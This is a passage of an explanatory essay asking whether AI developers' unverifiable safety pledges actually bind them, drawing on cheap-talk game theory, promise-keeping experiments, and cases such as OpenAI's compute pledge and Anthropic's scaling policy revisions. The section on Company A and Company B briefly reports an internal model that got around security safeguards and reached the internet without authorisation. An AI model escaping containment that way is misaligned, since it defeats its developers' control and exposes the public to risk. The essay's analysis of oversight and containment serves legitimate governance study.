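# Do AI safety pledges bind when nobody outside can check them?

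## What makes a safety pledge unverifiable, and what would it mean for it to bind?

A safety pledge is a public promise by an AI developer about how it will handle the risks of its own systems. A company may promise to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, or to stop work on it if no safeguard reduces the danger enough. The pledges that matter most come from frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside inspection of these companies, counts a model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best.

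In July 2023 seven companies agreed with the White House on eight pledges. The pledges, listed in full in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), include attacking their own models to find weaknesses, publishing reports on new models, and protecting model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies from North America, Asia, Europe and the Middle East went further. Each promised to publish a safety framework, a document setting out which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what safeguards each one triggers. Anthropic had published the first in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Nine of the twelve set conditions for halting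 a model's deployment, and eight for halting its development.

The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) collects the reasons companies gave at Seoul for making safety pledges. Amazon's general counsel spoke of establishing global norms, and a safety adviser to Elon Musk's xAI said the pledges would help lay the foundation for regulation at home. Self-interest also plays a part, because customers, investors and insurers want some assurance before they rely on a system they cannot inspect, and a company that writes its own promise picks the terms. Olson (2026) reports in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that two critics, the White House adviser David Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley, have pointed to the leading companies' incentive to broker a slowdown that preserves their lead.

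### Who can check a pledge

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines verification as any process or tool that gives one party more confidence that another is following the agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. The definition comes from work on treaties, but it applies equally well to companies. A pledge is unverifiable if rivals and the public cannot observe whether the company is keeping it. How hard a pledge is to verify depends mostly on what the company has promised to do.

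Anyone can check whether a company has kept a promise to publish, such as the promise made at Seoul to put a safety framework online. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of these frameworks, lists six companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had agreed to the pledges and had published no framework when METR compiled the list. But this kind of check shows only whether a document exists.

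A few promises can be checked by only one outside party. At the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, four developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had reportedly not given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). The institute knew whether it had received access, but everyone else had to wait for a journalist to report it.

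Promises about internal safeguards, security and computing budgets are harder to check. The White House pledge on model weights, for example, calls for limiting access to people whose jobs require it and for a programme to detect insider threats. Outsiders cannot tell from a released product whether either exists. Brundage and colleagues write that checking would require evidence such as records of how the company allocates its computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. Companies have some good reasons to keep such material private, since a detailed account of their defences would help thieves. The Seoul pledges, as reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), exempt disclosures that would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. So a company's public silence proves little about whether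 it keeps its pledges. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this limit in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which scored companies on public evidence alone.

Outside auditors help only partly. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. The auditor relies heavily on what the company chooses to share at the lower levels and can rule out serious deception only at the highest. In January 2026, they judged that the top two levels were not yet feasible.

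Some pledges are statements of intention, of the form "we would pause if", and nobody can check these until the moment comes. At Seoul the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that they would set themselves. In September 2026 the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace of development, even if it meant slower growth, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. The executives may well have meant it, but even an employee with access to every server could not confirm what they would do, because they had not yet had to decide. A chief executive can be sincere and still wrong about what he would do with a rival one month ahead. In most cases, the developer also decides whether the moment has come. Rost's main complaint about voluntary pledges, in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential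 Opacity* (2026), is that the companies define what safety means, test themselves against their own definition and interpret the results.

Vague wording also makes pledges hard to verify, even for an inspector with full access. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds the promises in the twelve published frameworks so loose that it is hard to determine whether a company has kept them. The 2023 pledges had the same weakness. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien (2023) point out that the companies agreed to release model weights "only when intended" without saying how anyone should decide that, and that nothing in the text tied the results of safety tests to the decision to release.

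### Company A and Company B

For example, Company A, a frontier developer, might announce that it will run its strongest unreleased models only in an isolated environment that has no route to the open internet and logs everything the model does. Company B, a close competitor, cannot look inside. The promise is worth having because containment can fail. According to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026 after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

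The word "only" makes Company A's promise hard to verify. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits the job of checking rules on AI into two parts: confirming that the computing a party declares follows the rules, and confirming that the party has no undeclared computing. If Company A gave its rival a tour of a well-guarded data centre, it would accomplish only the first part. A single copy of the model on another cluster would break the pledge, and the tour would not reveal it.

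What each party can observe looks roughly like this.

| Party | Can observe | Cannot observe |
|---|---|---|
| Company B and the public | The announcement, released products, departures of staff, incidents that reach the news | Where unreleased models run, or whether they exist |
| Company A's engineers and researchers | Access rights, network settings, logs, requests for exceptions | Projects that managers keep from them |
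| Company A's directors | Reports from managers, answers to their own questions | Whatever nobody passes upward |
| An auditor whom Company A hires | Records and interviews within the agreed scope | Systems outside that scope |
| A court with subpoena power | Emails, logs and sworn testimony, after the event | Records that nobody kept, breaches that nobody alleges |

Company B's row is nearly empty, so Company B cannot verify the pledge. But everyone on one floor of Company A's offices could know about a breach. The engineer who changed the network settings would know, a director could find out by asking the right question, and a judge could order the company to hand over its logs two years later. Everything that might hold a developer to an unverifiable pledge depends on people like these being able to learn what a rival cannot.

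The size of the gap in practice varies by company. Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a public account of its safety practices, describes an anonymous channel through which staff can report breaches of the company's safety policy, controls that require two people to approve access to its models, and regular risk reports to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with power to elect directors. Outsiders have to take most of this on trust as well. The six companies that signed an accord with the White House in September 2026 have promised similar measures. Each is to form an internal team to monitor safety and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the end of January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). These promises are voluntary too, and no deadline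 applies to the auditors' work. Still, if the companies keep them, more people will be in a position to notice a breach.

People who notice a violation may not report it. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes and staff interviews among the few verification methods that need no new technology, but they say it is unclear how well these work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Company A can hide a breach more easily if five people know about it than if fifty do.

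### What it means for a pledge to bind

A pledge has binding force if it changes what the developer does when breaking it would pay. Both halves of that test matter.

Suppose Company A pledges to isolate its models, but would have done so anyway because it fears theft. It keeps the pledge, but the pledge has no effect on its behavior. Now suppose that isolation delays each new model by two weeks, that Company B is close behind, and that Company A's managers would drop the isolation if they had never promised it. If they keep it because they expect resignations or a lawsuit otherwise, the pledge binds. A pledge can also bind more or less strongly. Managers might keep the same promise through a two-week delay but break it if the delay were six months, so the useful question is how much temptation the pledge can withstand.

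This makes the evidence hard to interpret. A company may have a perfect record of compliance because its pledge never required it to give anything up, and one breach under enormous pressure does not show that the pledge had no effect in the years before. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did to fulfil each promise, partly to clarify whether the promise changed what they did. That is very close to the test here, which outsiders rarely have the information to apply.

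On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pre-training, the long first stage of building a model, until at least January for reasons of safety and security. Lotz reports that the company acknowledges that slowing down puts it at a competitive disadvantage. The delay may be a real sacrifice, but Anthropic had already made the decision when it announced it, so it had no earlier promise to keep, and no outsider knows when the training would otherwise have begun. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also announced an experimental 14-day wait between training any model that "advances the frontier" and using it for research on improving later models. The wait will be a better test because sooner or later the company will have a model that could speed up its research and a promise not to use it for that research for two weeks, and its own researchers will know whether it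 kept the promise.

Binding force is distinct from legal enforceability. Wang and colleagues note that voluntary measures carry no penalties for noncompliance, and Ee and O'Brien doubted from the start how much force the 2023 pledges would have without legislation. But a company may keep a promise that no court would enforce because its engineers would walk out if it didn't, and it may ignore a legal duty if it expects nobody to discover the violation. A single firm can also have both legally required and voluntary commitments. Anthropic maintains one document to comply with California's SB 53, which obliges large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and a separate voluntary policy that in places goes beyond the law.

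Most people would say that Company A has a moral obligation to keep its word, if only because others have relied on it. That is true whether or not Company A keeps its word, so it cannot settle a question about how companies behave. The managers' sense of obligation helps make the pledge bind if it leads them to accept the two weeks' delay, but not if they feel guilty and connect the model to the internet anyway.

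### Three ways of not keeping a pledge

Company A can fail to keep its promise in different ways without anyone being able to show that it lied, and what could prevent the failure depends on how it happens.

In a **hidden breach**, the company breaks the pledge and lets others believe that it is keeping it. Company A would commit one if it moved a model to an ordinary cluster and left the announcement of its pledge on its website. The nearest known case is OpenAI's promise in July 2023 to give a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team working on how to control AI smarter than people. In May 2024 Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received that share. Baker and colleagues cite his article as evidence that developers have sometimes fallen short of promises to invest in safety. People on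 the team could see the shortfall while the public still believed the announcement. The promise set no yearly schedule, so a defender could have called it unfinished rather than broken, at least until OpenAI dissolved the team.

**Open revision** means changing or withdrawing the pledge in public. For example, Company A announces that, from next month, isolation will apply only to models above a certain size. The Seoul text allows this if companies publish their reasons. METR's *Published company policies* lists all nine versions of Anthropic's safety policy since September 2023, so anybody can compare them. But Rost observes that nobody outside the company had an effective way to object to the May 2025 revision.

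**Reinterpretation** means keeping a pledge's wording but reading it so that it no longer requires the burdensome act. For example, Company A decides that "isolated" covers a system with a filtered connection to the internet. The 2023 White House pledges promised a report for every significant new public release, and in March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its strongest model, without one. Google told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental, and published the report some weeks later. Whether Google breached the pledge depends on whether an experimental public release counts as "significant", which the pledge doesn't specify.

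A penalty for deception can apply to a company that secretly breaks its pledge, but it is much harder to apply to one that openly revises it, since that company has deceived nobody. So a pledge might bind Company A to be honest about its containment without binding it to maintain that containment. This would still help Company B, which would learn from an announced withdrawal that the models are no longer isolated, but it would do less for the people the isolation was supposed to protect.

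## Why would a rival ignore a promise it cannot check?

Company A announces that it runs its strongest unreleased models only in isolation. Company B must decide whether to isolate its own models, and would lose two weeks on each one if it did. If it trusts the announcement, perhaps it should. But Company A could have published the same words without meaning them, so Company B may not have learned anything.

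### Cheap talk

In economics, cheap talk means messages that are costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable, as Farrell and Rabin describe them in their 1996 survey of the theory, *Cheap Talk*. An unverifiable pledge need not be cheap talk, because a lawsuit or a walkout can make it expensive to break. But a pledge with nothing else behind it is cheap talk, so the theory is the right place to start.

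A claim can be informative even when nobody can check it. Farrell and Rabin imagine a job applicant who knows her own ability and an employer who doesn't. If able people enjoy the demanding job and less able people would be miserable in it, she tells the truth and the employer believes her. But if the demanding job pays better and everyone wants it, every applicant claims to be able and the employer learns nothing.

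In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) show that a speaker who wants to exaggerate only somewhat can be believed about which range the truth falls in, but not about its exact value. For example, suppose the quality of Company A's isolation is scored from 0 to 1, with every score equally likely, and Company A always wants Company B to think the score is 0.1 higher than it is. Company B can't believe an exact figure, because Company A would inflate it, but it can believe a report of "below 0.3" or "above 0.3". It would then guess the middle of that range, 0.15 or 0.65. If the true score is 0.3, Company A wants Company B to guess 0.4, which is equally far from both guesses, so it has no reason to prefer either report. Below 0.3 it prefers the lower report and above 0.3 the higher one, so it tells the truth. If Company A wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, Company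 B couldn't believe any report.

Safety frameworks may be so loosely worded partly because a precise claim from an interested party is no more believable than a vague one. But lawyers who want room for manoeuvre would also word them vaguely.

Farrell and Rabin point out that a rational listener can also always ignore cheap talk completely. If Company B treats every announcement as noise, Company A has no reason to make its announcements accurate, which justifies Company B in ignoring them. Farrell and Rabin find this absurd as a description of people who share a language. In their view, people start from what the words mean and then ask why the speaker would want them believed.

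### Two games

A pledge raises a further difficulty because it concerns what a company will do. Farrell and Rabin apply two tests to such statements. A statement is self-committing if the speaker wants to carry it out once others believe it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants others to believe it only when it is true.

Suppose Companies A and B have both promised to isolate their models, but neither can check whether the other does. The table gives two versions of what they might gain, in arbitrary units.

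| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the pledge | 3 each | 4 each |
| One breaks it alone | Breaker 4, keeper 1 | Breaker 3, keeper 1 |
| Both break it | 2 each | 2 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, Company B does better by breaking its pledge whatever Company A does. If Company A keeps its pledge, Company B gets a payoff of 3 by keeping its own and 4 by breaking it. If Company A breaks its pledge, Company B gets 1 by keeping and 2 by breaking. So Company B can ignore Company A's promise even if it believes it. Being able to check the promise wouldn't change this unless companies that failed the check were penalized.

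In the stag hunt, Company B wants to do whatever Company A does. If *q* is the probability that Company A keeps its pledge, Company B's expected payoff is 4*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + 3*q* if it keeps its own pledge and 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + *q* if it breaks it. Keeping is better when *q* is more than one half, so an announcement that raised Company B's estimate of *q* from 40% to 60% would lead it to keep its pledge instead of breaking it.

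The game theorist Robert Aumann objected in 1990 that talk shouldn't work even here. Suppose Company A intends to break its pledge, perhaps because it fears that Company B will break its own. Company A gets 3 if Company B keeps its pledge and only 2 if Company B breaks it, so Company A still wants Company B to believe its promise. The promise is self-committing but not self-signalling, and Aumann concluded that it "conveys no information about what the players will do". Farrell and Rabin took this objection seriously but suspected that talk would still help a good deal.

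Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested the disagreement on 252 people, mostly students, in Barcelona. One player in each pair ticked a box to show their intended move, and then both players moved. In the stag hunt, 94% of those who announced the cooperative move made it, and pairs reached the best outcome 86% of the time, compared with 16% in sessions without messages. In the prisoner's dilemma, most senders still announced cooperation, but only 7 of the 71 who did so cooperated. Receivers weren't fooled, and only 6 cooperated in response.

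A third version of the experiment, again with stag hunt payoffs, required senders to choose their move before writing the message. Only 57% of those who announced cooperation had chosen it. This is worrying for pledges about current practice, because Company A already knows where its models run when it writes the announcement. It is therefore more like these senders than like people who speak first and act afterwards.

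Whether AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on how much they value a lead compared with the risk of an accident. If a two-week lead could win a market, a company does best by breaking its pledge while its rival keeps to it. If a model escaping from Company A would lead to regulation of every developer, or if Company A's managers are afraid of such an escape, Company A may prefer that both companies take care. Company B can't see which of these describes its rival, and the answer may also change as the race nears its end.

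### When keeping a pledge pays

Something other than words has to change the payoffs if a pledge is to survive a prisoner's dilemma. Let *G* be what a developer gains by secretly breaking its pledge. Let *c* be the cost of breaking that is certain even if no outsider ever learns of it, such as the trouble of hiding the breach, the departure of engineers who won't take part, or a guilty conscience. With probability *p*, the exposure probability, someone who can punish the breach finds out, and the developer loses *L*. A breach is then worth *G* − *c* − *pL* on average, compared with keeping the pledge. The developer keeps it when that is less than zero, which means when

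***G* < *c* + *pL***

Suppose, with invented figures, that dropping the isolation is worth $100 million to Company A, costs it $20 million whether or not it is exposed, and costs it another $1 billion if it is. With a 5% chance of exposure, the expected cost is $70 million, so Company A breaks the pledge. With a 10% chance, the expected cost is $120 million, so it keeps the pledge. If the $20 million cost were instead more than $100 million, Company A would keep the pledge even with no chance of exposure.

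*G* depends on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma above it is 1 whatever the rival does, but in the stag hunt it is 1 − 2*q*, which is negative if the developer thinks its rival more likely than not to keep its own pledge. The condition should use the probability the managers believe in and only the part of the loss that falls on them. A chief executive who expects to leave in a year may not care much about a lawsuit three years away. The condition also compares keeping a pledge only with breaking it in secret. A developer that can openly withdraw the pledge with little penalty will do that instead, however large *L* is.

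The mechanisms that might hold a developer to its pledge act on different parts of this condition.

| Mechanism | Term | How it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | *L* | Customers, investors or recruits turn away after exposure |
| Employees | *c* and *p* | They refuse to help or resign, and they can tell outsiders |
| Boards and trusts | *c* and *p* | They can block a project or dismiss an executive, and they can ask questions |
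| Laws against false statements | *L* and *p* | Regulators can fine a company and demand its records |
| Securities law | *L* and *p* | Shareholders can sue, which gives their lawyers a reason to look for breaches |
| A rare but heavy penalty | *L* | A larger loss makes up for a small chance of exposure, within limits |
| Conditional pledges | *G* | The developer promises only what rivals also do, so it risks less by keeping its word |

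Company B can't look at Company A's servers, but it may be able to estimate how many people would know if Company A broke its promise and what would happen to Company A if one of them talked.

### Cooperation with a blurred view

Rivals sometimes cooperate even though they can't see what the others are doing. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled a cartel whose members agree to limit their output but can't observe one another's. All of them see the market price, which falls when somebody overproduces but also when demand happens to be weak. They agree on a trigger price, and whenever the market price drops below it, every firm returns to ordinary competition for a fixed period before the cartel resumes. Cheating raises a firm's immediate profit but makes a price war more likely, so it is unprofitable overall if the trigger price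 and the length of the price war are well chosen.

Price wars happen even though nobody cheats. Every firm can work out that the others had no reason to cheat and that weak demand caused the fall in price. They start a price war anyway, because cheating would be profitable from then on if they let the fall go unpunished. Green and Porter give an example, close to Porter's earlier estimates for American railway freight in the 1880s, in which the cartel has one price war a year on average, each lasting ten weeks.

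Their model suggests that *p* should be the extra chance of punishment a company faces for being careless. If a careful company has a 10% chance of being punished for an accident that wasn't its fault, and a careless one has a 15% chance, only the 5-point difference deters carelessness. This matters for containment because an AI model might escape from a company that kept every promise it made.

The arrangement would be hard to copy for safety pledges. A cartel's price falls when any member overproduces, but if Company A quietly moves a model to an ordinary cluster, Company B sees no effect, except perhaps on the speed of Company A's releases. Green and Porter also assume a stable industry, in which members always have future cooperation to lose. A developer that expects to win the race next year has much less to lose. Finally, the punishment is that everybody abandons the agreement for a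 while. This benefits a cartel's customers, but if Companies A and B punished each other by dropping their safeguards, the public would bear the risk.

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) modelled two AI developers racing for a large prize. At each step, a developer either follows safety precautions, which are slow and costly, or skips them and may suffer a disaster that loses it everything. Taking precautions is better for each developer and for everyone together when the risk of disaster is high, and skipping them is better for all when the risk is low. In between, both would do better if both took precautions, but each is tempted to skip them. If skipping precautions makes development one and a half times as fast, this middle range runs from a 33% to a 78% risk of disaster.

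Han and colleagues then let developers pledge safety to each other before the race. The pledge takes effect only if both agree, and the other developer or an outside institution can punish a developer that breaks it by slowing it down. Developers imitate successful strategies, so those strategies become common. In the lower part of the middle range, the strategy that comes to dominate is to pledge, keep the pledge with a partner who has also pledged, and punish a partner who cheats. Developers who never pledge face no punishment, so low-risk races stay fast. A rule that punished all unsafe work would slow those races needlessly.

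This is the theory's most encouraging result for voluntary pledges, but it assumes that whoever does the punishing can see that the pledge has been broken, so *p* is effectively 1. Company A and Company B don't satisfy that assumption. Even when cheating is visible, some developers that pledge and cheat survive if punishing slows the punisher as much as it slows the cheat. Han and colleagues suggest damaging a cheat's public reputation as a more efficient punishment, but that also requires somebody to notice the cheating.

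### Tying hands and sinking costs

Company A might try to show that it is serious by spending money up front or by arranging to suffer later if it breaks its promise. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished these two ways for a government to make another government believe a threat or a promise. He called the first sinking costs, as when a government mobilises troops, and the second tying hands, which typically works because voters will punish a leader who backs down. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, although this carries a greater risk of war.

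Company A would sink costs by building a separate data centre, visible to Company B, for its unreleased models. The money is gone whether or not Company A keeps its pledge, so it doesn't belong in *c* or *L*. But a company that planned to break the pledge would have less reason to spend it. The signal is weaker if the data centre would be useful anyway, and Company B can't tell from the building whether every copy of the model is inside. Company A would tie its hands by signing a contract to pay a large sum if anyone proved a breach, which raises *L*. But Company A could break its pledge with nobody watching, unlike a leader who backs down from a public threat, so the contract deters only in proportion to *p*.

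Later work complicates this account. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, shows that mobilising troops both sinks costs and ties hands, because it costs money and improves the odds of winning a war, and that bluffing then becomes possible. When Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, put hypothetical cases to members of Israel's parliament, both kinds of signal affected how resolved the politicians judged the other side to be. But Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, found in three controlled experiments that although players with more resolve sank more costs, receivers gave way less than senders expected. Company A could therefore spend heavily on its data centre and have less effect on Company B than it expected.

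### Promises that nobody can check

If exposure is impossible, *pL* is zero and only *c* is left. A selfish player with no conscience would have no *c* either and would break every uncheckable promise, but real people don't behave like this. David Sally's 1995 meta-analysis covered 130 experiments on social dilemmas, games in which each player does best by defecting but the group does best if everybody cooperates. People cooperated 47.4% of the time on average, and promises that the experimenters asked for raised cooperation by 12 to 30%, depending on the statistical model. A later meta-analysis, *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2009), put the effect of communication in general at about one standard deviation, which is large for an experiment of this kind.

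Unlike most of these games, the one in *Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) was designed to hide what people did. Player A can refuse to deal, in which case both get $5, or can trust player B. B can then either take $14 and leave A with nothing, or accept $10 and roll a die that gives A $12 five times out of six. If A gets nothing, A never learns whether B took the $14 or rolled and lost. In some sessions B could send A a written message beforehand, and promises to roll greatly increased cooperation. The *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* describes a repeat in which even the experimenters couldn't tell who had done what. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones, so fear of being watched doesn't explain them.

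Charness and Dufwenberg thought people kept their promises because they would feel guilty about disappointing someone who was counting on them. Vanberg's *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008) tested this against the simpler idea that people don't like to break their word. He had 192 students in Jena chat in pairs, after which a random draw gave one member of each pair the choice between keeping €14 and giving up €4 to roll a die for the other's benefit. Most of the students had promised in the chat to roll. In half of the pairs, Vanberg replaced the person on the receiving end with somebody from another pair. The chooser knew about the swap and could read what the new partner had been promised, but the new partner did not know about the swap.

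Students who had promised and still faced the same partner rolled 73% of the time. Those who had promised but now faced a stranger, to whom somebody else had made the same promise, rolled 54% of the time, although they thought the stranger expected it about as much. A person's own promise therefore added about 19 percentage points, even though nobody could expose a broken promise and keeping one had a small but real cost. This is close to a direct measurement of how strongly a promise binds. More than half would have rolled without it, and 27% of those who still faced the same partner broke their word.

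Charness's prisoner's dilemma, in which nine in ten senders went back on their announcement, seems to contradict this. Two features of the experiments probably explain much of the difference in results. Charness's senders ticked a statement of intention on a printed form, while Vanberg's students made promises in their own words. Charness's senders, like Company A, could also expect the other side to defect, whereas Vanberg's chooser faced no such risk because the other person had no move to make.

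None of these experiments involved a company, and I can think of no easy way to scale them up.

 

Some of the differences are reasons to doubt that *c* is large. The students gave up €4, while a frontier developer might give up hundreds of millions of dollars. Vanberg's students also felt bound by their own word but barely by somebody else's, even when the same person was relying on it. In Company A, the chief executive makes the announcement, but the engineer asked to open a connection to the internet may have joined a year later. If companies are like Vanberg's swapped pairs, the engineer would feel little obligation to keep the promise, and a new chief executive may feel no more.

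On the other hand, breaking the pledge at Company A takes the cooperation of several people, while a student in Jena could act alone. If one of those people feels bound by the pledge, because she helped to write it or took the job because of it, the managers have to overrule her, replace her or hide the breach from her. Each of these has a downside for them even if the public never hears of it.

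## Have developers kept the pledges that outsiders could not check?

Experiments with students are limited evidence of how AI developers behave, so this section looks at what developers have done since 2023. Much of the evidence comes from the developers themselves, but it is enough to sort the better-known pledges into those that companies kept, secretly broke, openly revised or reinterpreted.

### The White House pledges

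Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen companies that had signed the 2023 pledges by the end of 2024. They split the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The pledge to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for weights, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits which staff can reach the weights. A company earned a point only if its own published documents showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers scored every company independently and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team then settled the disagreements.

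The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). No other company scored above 53%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices already fitted the pledges better. The signing date probably doesn't explain the gap. Inflection, one of the first seven, scored only 37%, and the other six were the only members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety association, when the researchers did their scoring. If large companies with an existing interest in safety score best, the scores are weak evidence of whether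 the pledges bind, because these companies are the most likely to have done the same things without a pledge. All sixteen companies earned the point for reporting what their models can do, but such reports also advertise the models.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven scored zero, and none met all three indicators. Only Anthropic documented a programme for insider threats. This pledge is the most like Company A's of the eight, because nobody outside a company can see who has access to its weights.

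Eleven companies scored zero, which means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence that they had kept their promise, not that they broke it. Except for the pledge on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish such evidence, and some of the eleven build few models of their own. Wang and colleagues note that at least one company met each of the three indicators, so the others could probably disclose more without much security risk. That is a fair criticism of the companies' openness, but it doesn't show what they do in private.

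High scores can mislead too. The pledge to label AI-generated audio and images had the highest average, 92%, partly because half of the companies made no such models and so passed automatically. The eleven companies that scored zero on securing model weights should be classified as "unknown", because a company that isolated its models but published nothing about it would have scored the same as one that left them on an ordinary server.

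### The Seoul frameworks

The sixteen companies at Seoul had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their safety frameworks. Anyone could see whether they did, so their record is a useful comparison for the pledges that outsiders cannot check.

Three of the sixteen (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) already had a framework. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs within about a week of the Paris summit. xAI published a draft and promised a finished version within three months, but took about six. In December 2025 METR counted twelve companies with frameworks, two of which, Nvidia and Magic, were not among the original sixteen. So ten of the sixteen had published a framework as promised, some of them late. The other six, including IBM and Samsung, had published nothing. Inflection, one of the six, had lost most of its staff to Microsoft before Seoul and was no longer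 competing to build the strongest models, so a framework would have had less to cover.

The rush to publish before the Paris summit is good evidence that the pledge changed what some companies did. Meta and Amazon could have published their frameworks at any time, and both did so in the week they were due. Coming European rules may have helped, but they don't explain the timing. But the pledge was easy to keep, since a company could make its own framework as loose as it liked.

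The six developers that published nothing broke their pledge openly. They don't fit any of the three ways of failing to keep a pledge, because they didn't conceal anything, revise the pledge or offer a clever reading of its text.

### OpenAI's fifth

OpenAI's promise to give one of its teams a fifth of its computing power is still the closest known case to a hidden breach. According to sources in Kahn's Fortune report, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and never made clear how the company would count the 20%. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

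How the promise is counted matters because it ran over four years. At a steady rate, the team would have received about 4% after ten months, when Leike left. If the company had planned to deliver most of it in the final year, the team might have received almost nothing by then without the company breaking its promise.

That summer, after US senators asked about the promise, OpenAI gave a different account of it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that at least 20% of computing resources would go to safety efforts "across the entire company", and OpenAI told the senators that the promise had never been limited to one team. The original announcement did say that the company expected many teams to contribute. But it was about solving one research problem, how to control AI much smarter than people, whereas "safety efforts" could include testing products before release, which OpenAI would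 have to do anyway. OpenAI gave this looser reading after it had probably broken the original promise without disclosing it. Without figures on how OpenAI divides its computing power, outsiders cannot tell whether it has kept even the looser version.

The four years don't technically end until July 2027. OpenAI has far more computing power now than it had in 2023, so a fifth of what it had then would be a much smaller share of its total today. Keeping the promise would have taken a large share only in the first year or two, when the team was asking for it.

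### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has the fullest record of any pledge by an AI developer, because the company publishes every version and its reasons for each change. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) called the policy "a public commitment to a concrete framework" that would "evolve over time".

The policy defined AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, each a set of safeguards against misuse and theft. If a model became capable enough to be dangerous in a specified way, such as by helping people make biological weapons, it would need the safeguards of the next level. If those weren't ready, Anthropic would have to stop. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models outran its safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to British government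 proposals, was more direct and described the "commitment to pause the scaling" as perhaps the most notable part of the policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research centre GovAI, also describes the first version as a commitment to pause if adequate safeguards weren't in place.

Anthropic reviewed its own compliance with the policy after a year, and its log of policy changes still lists the lapses it found (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests, due every three months, three days late. It had replaced some of the specified test tasks without updating the policy, though it was unclear whether the wording required an update. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that none of this had posed more than minimal risk, and in version 2.0 it lengthened the interval between tests to six months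 and clarified the wording.

That one review contains a small hidden breach, a reinterpretation and an open revision. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the lapses, since no outsider could have found them. But an admission of small faults is weak evidence that there were no large ones, because a company hiding something worse could have published the same list.

The policy's biggest test so far came in May 2025, when Anthropic turned on ASL-3 safeguards for its newest model because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. The safeguards included filters that screen what users ask and what the model answers. In Anthropic's own tests, an earlier version of the filters added about 24% to the computing needed to run the model. Anthropic (2026) says that it developed increasingly accurate filters in order to comply with the policy. If so, the pledge bound the company,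 since it made Anthropic do something expensive that it would otherwise have done later or less well. Only Anthropic can know whether the policy was the reason, and it also describes the cost as reasonable.

Anthropic had loosened the policy twice in the weeks before it activated ASL-3. In March 2025, it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before it developed models at the level below. In May, eight days before the activation, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that mass misuse by ordinary users was the main danger at this level, and that the few employees able to steal the model hardly affected the risk. The argument is reasonable, but the timing is awkward, because a company gains most from weakening a rule just as the rule is about to apply, which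 is also when it learns most about the rule's flaws.

### Version 3.0

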